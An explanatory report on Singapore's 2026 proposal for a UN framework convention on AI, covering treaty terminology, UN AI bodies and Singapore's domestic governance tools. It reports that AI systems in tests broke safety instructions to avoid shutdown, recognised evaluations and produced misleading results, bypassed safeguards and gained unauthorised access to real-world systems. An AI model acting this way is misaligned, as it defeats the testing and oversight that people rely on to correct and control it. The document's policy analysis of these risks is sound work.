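# Singapore's call for a United Nations convention on artificial intelligence

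## What Singapore proposed in September 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked other governments to consider a United Nations convention on artificial intelligence (AI), a treaty that would bind the states that chose to join it. On 25 September, in a conversation in New York at the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation that works on relations with Asia, he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), a report by an Indian news agency. On 26 September, also in New York, he gave Singapore's national statement to the UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat. He said that states "must explore all options" and named one of them, a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework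 convention on AI safety* (2026), an article in Singapore's Straits Times.

Balakrishnan said only that states must explore a convention. He tabled no draft text, and Garekar's account of the twenty-minute speech mentions no timetable or request for a vote. He was firmer about the need for rules, saying that states "must collectively formulate new rules" for new technologies, but only that they "may also need" a new international institution. He therefore committed Singapore to the view that AI needs international rules, but left open whether a treaty is the way to get them.

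### Why Singapore, and why the General Assembly

Balakrishnan has sat in Singapore's parliament since 2001 and has been foreign minister since October 2015. *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's participation* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists his former posts, which include the environment ministry and, from 2014 to 2021, the Smart Nation Initiative, the government's programme for using digital technology in public services and daily life. He trained as a medical doctor, according to the moderator of a Washington event in *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Opening Remarks* (2025).

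He speaks for a city-state of 700 square kilometres and about 6 million people, where no company builds AI models at the leading edge. He said at the Asia Society, according to IANS, that Southeast Asia was unlikely to compete with the United States and China in developing such models but could excel at using AI. A country in that position buys AI that others make and takes on its risks. It has little influence over how the makers behave, and international rules are one of the few ways to gain more.

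Balakrishnan made this argument for rules in general before he applied it to AI. He told the Assembly that shared rules "constrain the capricious exercise of power" and leave a state more room to decide for itself even when others are stronger, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026). Singapore has long held this position. Ten years earlier to the day, in *Small States in an Uncertain World*, Balakrishnan (2016) told the Assembly that the UN was "essential for the survival and prosperity of small states".

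Singapore's place between the two AI powers probably matters as well. In July 2026 Balakrishnan told H.R. McMaster of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, that Singapore's trade is more than three times its GDP and that the country makes about a tenth of the world's semiconductors, the chips on which AI runs. It needs both Washington and Beijing to trust it and, in his words, refuses "to be boxed into a binary choice" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's interview*, 2026). Such a country would find it easier to adopt a UN rule than a rule from either capital.

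The UN Security Council can also make decisions that bind every member state, but it has only 15 seats, and any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision. Singapore was not a member when the Council held an open debate on AI in September 2025, so Balakrishnan (2025), in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan at the UN*, spoke as a guest. In the General Assembly, every state has one vote and nobody has a veto. Gafoor (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor, Permanent Representative to the UN*, pointed out on Singapore's behalf that most of the Assembly's members are small states. Singapore also convenes the Forum of Small States, an informal group that has about 108 members according to Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*. That is more than half the Assembly, although the group does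 not vote as a bloc.

Small states can also gain influence at the UN by leading negotiations. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* gives two examples that Balakrishnan likes to cite. Rena Lee, a Singaporean ambassador, presided over the negotiations for the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters that belong to no country. Burhan Gafoor chaired a UN working group on cyber-security that reached consensus among the major powers.

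A majority of small states can start treaty talks in the Assembly and approve the resulting text. The drawback is that they cannot make the United States or China join, and companies in those two countries build the most capable models.

### The treaty terms

A convention is a treaty, usually open to many states, that binds only those that ratify it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Balakrishnan invoked on both days, is an example.

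A framework convention only states aims and general duties and sets up permanent bodies, leaving the detailed obligations to later agreements. In the block of flats, the households would agree to keep the building in good repair, meet once a year and elect a treasurer, but would decide later who pays for the roof. The UN's 1992 climate convention is the best-known example, and Garekar used it to explain the idea.

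A protocol is a separate, later treaty under the framework convention that adds specific obligations for the states that join it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, set greenhouse gas emissions targets for richer countries, which the climate convention itself had not done. A state can belong to a framework convention for decades without joining any of its protocols.

Joining a treaty normally takes two steps. A government signs the treaty to show that it intends to join, and the state later ratifies it to confirm that the treaty is binding, often after a vote in parliament. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, so its emissions target never took legal effect. Most treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they bind anyone. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 and reached that number in September 2025, which set its entry into force for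 January 2026.

A General Assembly resolution is a decision of the UN's member states. It generally does not bind them, but it can open treaty negotiations. Many years can pass between a resolution and a treaty. Southeast Asian states have a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of their region. It is an ordinary treaty rather than a framework convention, but it has a protocol for the nuclear powers to join. Every two years the region's governments bring a resolution about the treaty to the Assembly. They were still looking for nuclear powers willing to "sign and ratify" the protocol when Lim (2025) spoke for Singapore in *Statement by Brandon Lim First Secretary at the General Debate*.

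Balakrishnan spoke on 26 September in the General Debate, the yearly session in which each member state gives a national statement to the General Assembly. There is little debate, and the Assembly takes no decision on the statements. The audience is unusually senior, however. CNA's *Wars, geopolitical divides, AI and climate change test global cooperation* (2026) put the expected attendance that week at nearly 130 heads of state and government. A statement usually covers a country's foreign policy as a whole, and AsiaOne reported that Balakrishnan discussed the law of the sea, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and regional trade pacts before he came to AI.

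### Exploring, proposing and negotiating a treaty

A government explores a treaty when it says that the idea deserves discussion. No text exists at that point, and the government can drop the matter later with almost no consequences. It proposes a treaty when it puts forward a text for others to accept or reject, such as a draft treaty or a draft resolution asking the General Assembly to open talks. States negotiate once they have a mandate, a chair and meeting dates, and their delegates begin to argue over the wording.

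By this measure Singapore was exploring the idea of a convention on 26 September. At the UN, a proposal normally means a document, and there was none. The speech was still more than a casual suggestion, because a national statement sets out a government's position and the minister gave the treaty a title in front of the whole Assembly, so "Singapore proposed a convention" is not wrong in everyday English.

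The press mostly used the stronger verbs. Garekar's headline uses "proposes", while IANS's headline and Eco-Business' *Singapore urges UN convention on AI safeguards as global risks mount* both use "urges". The IANS report opens by saying that Balakrishnan called for talks on a convention, but it then quotes his question.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A model can lose this status within months, without changing, because newer models overtake it. Drafters of a treaty on frontier models therefore need a definition that will not go out of date before enough states ratify the treaty.

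An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. If someone asks about a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot suggests flights, whereas an agent books and pays for them, and rebooks if one is cancelled overnight. Balakrishnan spoke about AI agents at the Asia Society. In the Assembly he referred to "autonomous systems", a term that includes agents but ordinarily also covers driverless cars and weapons that select their own targets.

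Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. By this definition, a driver whose brakes work only on most days has already lost control of the car. The system does not have to be hostile or want anything. An AI agent that keeps sending payments after its owner has told it to stop would be a small example. Balakrishnan raised a much larger one when he asked the Assembly whether it wanted the nuclear button in the hands of a human being or an AI. He listed loss of control first among three risks, ahead of misuse by rogue actors and of political and economic disruption.

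### Two meanings of "safeguards"

In nuclear law, safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They are meant to detect cheating, whereas safeguards in the ordinary sense, such as a fence round a swimming pool, are meant to prevent accidents.

Singapore's diplomats use "safeguards" in its nuclear sense when discussing nuclear matters. In the statement on the nuclear-weapon-free zone, Lim credited the IAEA with strengthening "nuclear safety, security and safeguards". Safety means preventing accidents, security means preventing theft and sabotage, and safeguards means checking for diversion. On AI, Balakrishnan has used the word in its ordinary sense. At a UN meeting in 2023, he wanted safeguards that would protect privacy and transparency and build trust, according to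 Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023). In the 2026 statement, he said that "our safeguards must keep pace" and then discussed testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, had already used the word in the same way when it warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to IT-Online.

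He also named the IAEA, together with the International Telecommunication Union, as a model for a possible AI institution. In Garekar's report, the function he mentioned was "setting common technical standards", and nothing she quotes from him asks for inspections. Still, someone who hears "safeguards" and "IAEA" in one speech may well think of inspectors. The difference would be large for a treaty, because safeguards in the ordinary sense could mean that each state promises to have AI systems tested at home, while safeguards in the nuclear sense would mean letting outsiders into data centres to check.

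Several outlets replaced "safeguards" with "safety". Garekar's headline refers to a convention "on AI safety", and so does the summary of a television report by Zaidi (2026), *Singapore calls for common international rules and safeguards on AI*. Most readers will not have noticed the difference, but "AI safety" is also the name of a research field that works mainly on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm through malfunction or misuse. Much of that work leaves aside the disruption of jobs and politics that Balakrishnan put on his list. Other headlines kept "safeguards" but dropped other terms. Eco-Business left out "framework", which conveys that the detailed obligations would come later. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) left out "convention", and a UN framework without a convention can be a non-binding list of principles.

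## AI at the United Nations and in Singapore's policy, 2023 to August 2026

Nothing the UN General Assembly adopted on AI before September 2026 required governments or companies to change how they build or use it. From 2023 on, the UN set up an advisory body, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting, and Singapore welcomed all three. In the same years, Singapore's ministers called for dialogue, norms and guardrails, and the government relied mostly on voluntary tools at home.

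### The advisory body and the 118 countries

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 and gave it twelve months to recommend how the world should govern AI. The UN chose the body's 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries but served as individuals, so they could not commit their governments to anything, and their advice had no legal force.

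*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, counts which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These ranged from the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, to a declaration that ministers issued in Seoul in 2024. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. Singapore was not among the 118 because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in 2023.

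The figure is a good guide to which countries took part when richer countries drew up their principles. It is less reliable as a count of those that had agreed to anything on AI, because the Advisory Body left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts. Nearly every country had adopted one of those texts, a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Most of the seven initiatives were declarations of principle, and only the Council of Europe's drafting group was working on a treaty, so for the 118 countries, being left out mostly meant having no say in discussions.

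The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, among them a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency. Its members wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They named developments that could change this assessment: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They added that because AI systems are so fast and opaque, a government that waits for the threat to appear may respond too late.

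### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

World leaders took up two of the seven recommendations within days. At the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology, as an annex to a General Assembly resolution. The United Nations traces the scientific panel to the Compact, which is also the origin of the dialogue. Every member state had a say in the Compact, but it is not a treaty, and it left the details of the panel and the dialogue for later.

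Diplomats took another eleven months to settle those details, and the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement. The panel writes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant" but "non-prescriptive", meaning that it may tell governments what the evidence shows but not which rules to adopt.

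The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its two co-chairs write a summary at the end of each meeting.

Governments had trimmed the Advisory Body's design. The Advisory Body wanted two dialogues a year and hoped states would use them to share information about serious AI incidents. Governments agreed to one a year, and incidents are not on its list of topics. The Advisory Body had also suggested that the panel commission research on when the world might need an AI agency, but the resolution does not give it this task. Governments provided no new money, so the UN Secretariat has to support both bodies "within existing resources", which donors may supplement. Both bodies may deal only with civilian AI.

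One paragraph of the resolution comes a little closer to negotiation. In 2027 the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. A government that wanted treaty talks could raise them there, but the resolution does not mention a treaty.

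### The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, this time by a vote, because the United States asked for one. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, objected even though the Panel can only advise. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

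Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the Panel. Its members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Singaporean, Leslie Teo. They had less than five months to write their first report. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made record, Bengio told the Assembly on 19 June about the Panel's seven working groups, weekly full meetings and a retreat in Madrid. He asked governments to keep paying for such retreats. Ressa warned delegates that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move toward the centre, so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

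In its report of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. The panel wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that cases of agents doing so are accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and producing misleading results, which weakens testing, the main tool companies and governments have for finding dangerous behaviour.

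The Panel saw AI agents as a break with earlier systems because an agent can do damage before anyone has looked at what it is doing. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. It argued that institutions developed around software with a person in the loop do not fit systems that act on their own. Nearly every set of AI principles includes human oversight, but the Panel found that nobody has yet turned this into a measurable requirement. It also doubted the usual remedy of putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, because this does not automatically improve the result.

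The report also found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data companies choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. This may be the report's most practical finding for a small state, because a government that cannot test a model has to trust either its maker or someone else's tests.

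The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make rules, but AI develops so quickly that rules may come too late to help if governments wait for it. Supporters of a convention can use this to argue for starting early, since treaties take years. Sceptics can point out that the Panel found only limited evidence that existing governance instruments work, could draw no clear conclusion about how AI will affect jobs, and said that how much AI raises the risk of deliberately caused pandemics is poorly understood.

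In 2024 the Advisory Body named the prospect of uncontrollable AI as a possible reason to reconsider creating an agency. The Panel's findings are directly relevant to that condition, but governments have not asked its members whether the condition has been met, and the members are not allowed to recommend an agency on their own initiative.

Some accounts of the report credit the whole Panel with more than it agreed on. Johnson's UN News article, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, dates the warning to June 2026 and attributes to the Panel a sentence about AI causing "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". That sentence is Bengio's. In the United Nations (2026) press release of 1 July, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause such harm. In the text that all 40 members worked on, the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing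 its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Ressa's remark about the floor and the ceiling probably explains this difference in degree.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Panel presented its report to governments on 6 July 2026, the first day of the Global Dialogue in Geneva. All 193 member states could attend and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers. For many of the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count, this was their first large international meeting on governing AI.

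The Dialogue was not a negotiation, although GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* described it as one. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, told the opening session that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", according to UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene*. But he hoped the Dialogue would spark "a sort of San Francisco moment for AI". Governments signed the UN Charter, a treaty, in San Francisco in 1945.

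Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. The only ban he sought under international law was on weapons that select and kill people without human control. He raised the issue even though he knew the Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

The co-chairs' summary is not binding. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence". Delegates broadly agreed that AI can help development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape who benefits. They also broadly agreed that human rights, and children in particular, need protection, and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Loss of control is not among the four areas, although the Panel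 had raised it with delegates.

The consultations before the meeting, in which governments and others sent in more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, help to explain why. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and institutions, while most other groups ranked safety first. A minister whose country has few engineers and little computing power may well worry less about a frontier model escaping human control than about having no access to one. A convention that covered only safeguards would offer that minister fairly little.

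As Tanner and colleagues point out, the Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, whereas the Panel's members serve three-year terms.

### How Singapore's wording changed

Balakrishnan was already calling for UN talks on AI in war a month before the Advisory Body began work. In his national statement to the General Assembly on 22 September 2023, *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System* (Balakrishnan, 2023), he said that AI-enabled weapons would leave leaders far less time to decide. People might not be "in the firing loop", he said, but they would be "on the firing line". He feared that this would make accidental wars and escalation more likely. He also said, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, that the world was on the verge of AI agents able to negotiate and transact with one another.

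He called for "an inclusive global dialogue" at the UN and urgent thought about the oversight of such weapons. That week he had signed the High Seas Treaty for Singapore, and in the same speech he praised it as a legally binding instrument. For AI, he asked for the same "constructive spirit" but not a treaty. He expected the UN to establish norms, which are standards of behaviour that usually have no legal force.

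The UN did set up a dialogue, but it excludes the military uses he had talked about. Governments discuss those in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, Balakrishnan welcomed the Global Digital Compact. Balakrishnan (2024) argued in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's National Statement* that countries needed "common rules" to unlock the potential of digital technologies and limit their risks, but he did not specify whether the rules should be binding.

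Balakrishnan returned to the subject of war a year later, in the Security Council debate of 25 September 2025. He argued that deterrence had worked for eighty years because each side assumed it was dealing with human beings, with inhibitions and an instinctive value for life. If leaders hand decisions about war to AI systems, he said, that assumption no longer holds, and in the worst case nuclear deterrence could fail. He thought it vital to have "guardrails in place" (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*).

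Balakrishnan saw three roles for the Council. It could use AI in its own work, for instance to spot a crisis early. It could host regular exchanges of experience between governments. It might also have to coordinate the response if an incident involving AI led states to misread one another and drift towards conflict. He said only that "we cannot rule out" this third role, but it was the closest he came in 2025 to proposing that an international body have real authority over AI. He added that Singapore had adopted four principles for AI in its own armed forces: responsibility, reliability, robustness and safety.

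Two days later he gave Singapore's national statement, *Renewing Our Commitment to Multilateralism in an Era of Turbulence* (Balakrishnan, 2025), which devoted one of its 28 numbered paragraphs to AI. He said that the technology could help with conflict prevention, peacekeeping and humanitarian work but "requires guardrails". He mentioned the High Seas Treaty again, this time first in a list of proofs that multilateral diplomacy still works, but again did not suggest a treaty for AI.

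Nor did Singapore's minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, in the first half of 2026. In February she said the UN's value lay in its "legitimacy and inclusiveness". She thought governments already largely agreed on principles such as transparency and fairness, and that the hard part was putting them into practice, with test methods that work under different countries' rules. GovInsider reported that at the Geneva Dialogue in July she spoke about practical guidelines, updated laws and work with international bodies on technical standards.

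None of these speeches, as published or reported, contains a call for a treaty on AI. The idea first appears in this series in September 2026, when Balakrishnan raised a framework convention. He had already called for "common rules" in 2024, and he now added a legal form for them. He also widened the subject. In 2023 and 2025 he spoke mostly about the use of AI by armies and governments, but the three risks he named in 2026 include misuse by rogue actors and economic disruption.

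It is harder to say why he changed his wording. The Panel's report came out less than three months before the speech, and his line about safeguards keeping pace resembles the warning that the UN published with it, though the phrase is common enough for this to be a coincidence. But the report did give him a UN document in which scientists from every region agreed that nobody can reliably control the most autonomous systems, and he had no such document in 2025.

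### The Forum of Small States

Singapore founded the Forum of Small States in 1992. The Forum cannot bind its members, and Singapore's own speeches do not represent the group. It is useful to Singapore mainly because it provides regular contact with many of the General Assembly's members.

Singapore keeps the group useful by giving its members practical help. In 2022 it launched Digital FOSS, in which members learn from one another about digital technology. In 2024 it published an AI Playbook for Small States with Rwanda, to help governments use AI for the public good. Officials who have relied on such help are more likely to listen when Singapore wants their votes. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the judges of the International Court of Justice, for example, and in 2025 Balakrishnan announced that Singapore would nominate Rena Lee, who led the High Seas Treaty talks,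 to the court.

The Forum could turn Singapore's call for an AI convention into a request from dozens of countries, though its members may have other priorities. Digital FOSS and the playbook are both about learning to use AI, which is close to what governments ranked first before Geneva. If Singapore wants small states to support a convention, it will probably have to offer training and access to AI as part of the deal.

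### Singapore's rules and tools at home

Singapore has no general AI law. Companies that use AI must obey ordinary laws, such as the one on personal data, and since 2024 it has been illegal to publish realistic deepfakes of candidates during an election. Most of what the government has issued specifically on AI is voluntary.

Of Singapore's domestic policies, its guidance on AI agents is the closest to what Balakrishnan discussed in New York. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. An online shop that wants an agent to handle refunds could apply the framework's four parts as follows.

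1. *Assess and limit the risks before starting.* The shop decides whether refunds are a suitable job for an agent at all. It then gives the agent access to orders and refunds but not to prices or card numbers, and sets a maximum amount per day.
2. *Make people meaningfully accountable.* The shop names a manager who answers for the agent and has to approve any refund above, say, 200 dollars. It also checks now and then that the manager is reading the requests and not just clicking "approve".
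3. *Use technical controls throughout.* Before launch, staff test the agent on invented complaints, including some with hidden instructions to pay out more. The shop then starts with a few customers, keeps logs and makes sure that somebody can switch the agent off.
4. *Enable users to act responsibly.* Customers learn that they are dealing with an agent and how to reach a person, and staff get training in what the agent tends to get wrong.

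The framework is guidance, so a shop that ignores it doesn't break any rules. But the shop is still responsible under existing law for what its agent does. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, for example, the data protection law applies.

AI Verify, which IMDA launched in 2022, is a testing framework with software that companies can run on their own AI systems. A company runs technical tests, for example of whether a model treats groups of people differently, and answers questions about its internal processes. It then gets a report it can show to customers or regulators. There is no pass mark, and using AI Verify is voluntary. A later toolkit, Project Moonshot, runs similar tests on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

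Singapore has promoted this approach abroad. It chairs the working group on AI governance of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which has a regional guide on AI governance and ethics and is working towards shared safety benchmarks, according to Teo. Singapore has twice organised a challenge in which people from the Asia-Pacific region try to make AI models misbehave in different languages and cultural settings. In May 2026 it hosted more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including frontier developers and government safety institutes. They agreed on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that includes the management of autonomous agents, GovInsider reported. The list does not oblige anyone to do the research, but the meeting brought frontier developers to Singapore, whose government has no other leverage over them.

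The proposed international standard ISO/IEC 42119-8 is part of the same effort. ISO and IEC are the two main international standards bodies, and the proposal covers how to test generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text. If testers in different countries follow the same method, a government without its own laboratory can make better use of results from elsewhere. That would help with the problem that Teo described in February and that the Panel found in most countries. An ISO/IEC standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

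## The joint declaration of 21 September 2026 and the positions of the United States and China

Two months before Balakrishnan raised the idea of a convention, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help the world control the speed of AI development. In September Norway's prime minister voiced similar warnings, and he and Finland's president soon produced a declaration that Singapore and 17 other countries joined. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

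### The calls from inside the industry

The employees published their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. It started with 1,134 signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. Company leaders also signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

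Their concern was automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems. The companies believe they could be close to this. If so, each generation of models could speed up work on the next, and capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Governments and companies might then want to "buy time" for security measures and oversight. The signatories wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to buy that time across the whole frontier.

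They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, they did not call for a stop or a pause. They also did not say when the tools should be used. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and the statement gives no example of a tool. One example might be a meter that shows outsiders how much of a data centre's computing power goes into training new models.

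Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its title why the companies did not slow down on their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, which keep advancing. The signatories thought that countries face the same pressure. A treaty is a classic solution because everyone accepts the limit at the same time, but it only works if each party can check on the others, which is a good reason to want the tools for checking before the treaty.

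The letter went to Washington, not to the UN. Earlier in July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI. According to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, although they disagreed about Washington's role. An American company would naturally write to Washington, since the US government already has legal power over it. For Singapore, a body led by the United States would mean living with rules it had no vote on.

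The warnings became blunter in September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, and monitoring means noticing when it does not. His company had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, days earlier.

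On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace The Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay calling on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that in six to twelve months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported the call. Nobody could test Amodei's forecast in September, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all disclosed since July that some of their models had got into other organisations' computer systems.

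It was unusual for three competitors to agree on this in public. But a chief executive who sincerely wants everyone to slow down can still continue at full speed until the others slow down. The September calls therefore strengthened the case for government action more than they changed what the companies had to do.

### Teo on 17 September and Tan on 24 September

Singapore's government joined the discussion on 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay, when Josephine Teo, the digital minister, compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post. She wrote that thousands of standards and regulations cover how companies build and service aircraft and how airports and airspace work, and that neither passengers nor crew would board without them. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote.

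In Lee's account, Teo did not take sides on whether companies should slow down. She wrote that safeguards for advanced AI were still taking shape and needed more research and testing, which takes time. For Singapore, this meant developing ways to test AI systems, becoming better at evaluating advanced models and giving companies practical guidance. She wrote that as AI grows more capable, "its safeguards must keep pace". Balakrishnan told the General Assembly almost the same thing nine days later. His own government was already using the phrase, so he need not have taken it from the UN's Scientific Panel.

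Teo's comparison with aviation can be extended. The international rules for civil aviation rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, which also created a UN agency to set technical standards. Countries that cannot meet a standard have to tell the agency, so that others know. But the treaty came after four decades of powered flight, when governments knew far more about why aircraft crash than anyone now knows about why AI agents break their instructions.

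Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, was more specific on 24 September. He spoke at a forum in Singapore whose organiser, Business China, promotes ties between Singapore and China. By then Singapore had joined the declaration. "The point is not to make every country regulate AI in the same way," he said, according to Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*. He wanted countries to agree on a few practical things:

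- credible ways to evaluate what a model can do, above all whether it can help with advanced cyber-operations or biological research or take actions on its own
- the point at which extra safeguards should apply, for instance limits on the tools a model can reach, logs of what it does, and a way for operators to intervene
- reports on serious failures, so that countries can learn from each other's accidents, and channels of communication that stay open "even when competition is intense"

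Countries could do everything on Tan's list without a treaty. Two governments could exchange letters agreeing to warn each other about runaway AI agents, much as the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 with a short memorandum. The list would also make a sensible first protocol to a framework convention, because it covers matters on which states with very different laws could cooperate.

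### How the declaration came about

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, started telephoning other leaders because of warnings from the AI industry. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The report appeared on 16 September, before the declaration.

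*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Støre texted Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney had his own idea for a global body for "technology stability" that would help to set norms and limits. Støre drafted the declaration with Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland.

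Leaders agreed on the declaration by telephone in about a week, so it had to be short and could not settle much. The speed also shows that many governments were ready to endorse a joint statement.

### The text, clause by clause

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the official version, has a short preamble and three numbered requests. In the preamble, the leaders write that capable AI systems have recently bypassed safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which addresses a concern poorer countries had raised before the Geneva Dialogue.

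The leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that people must develop and use it in line with international law. This is the firmest sentence in the declaration and the hardest to apply, because it includes no definition of control and no test for it. The Scientific Panel had found the same gap in other AI principles.

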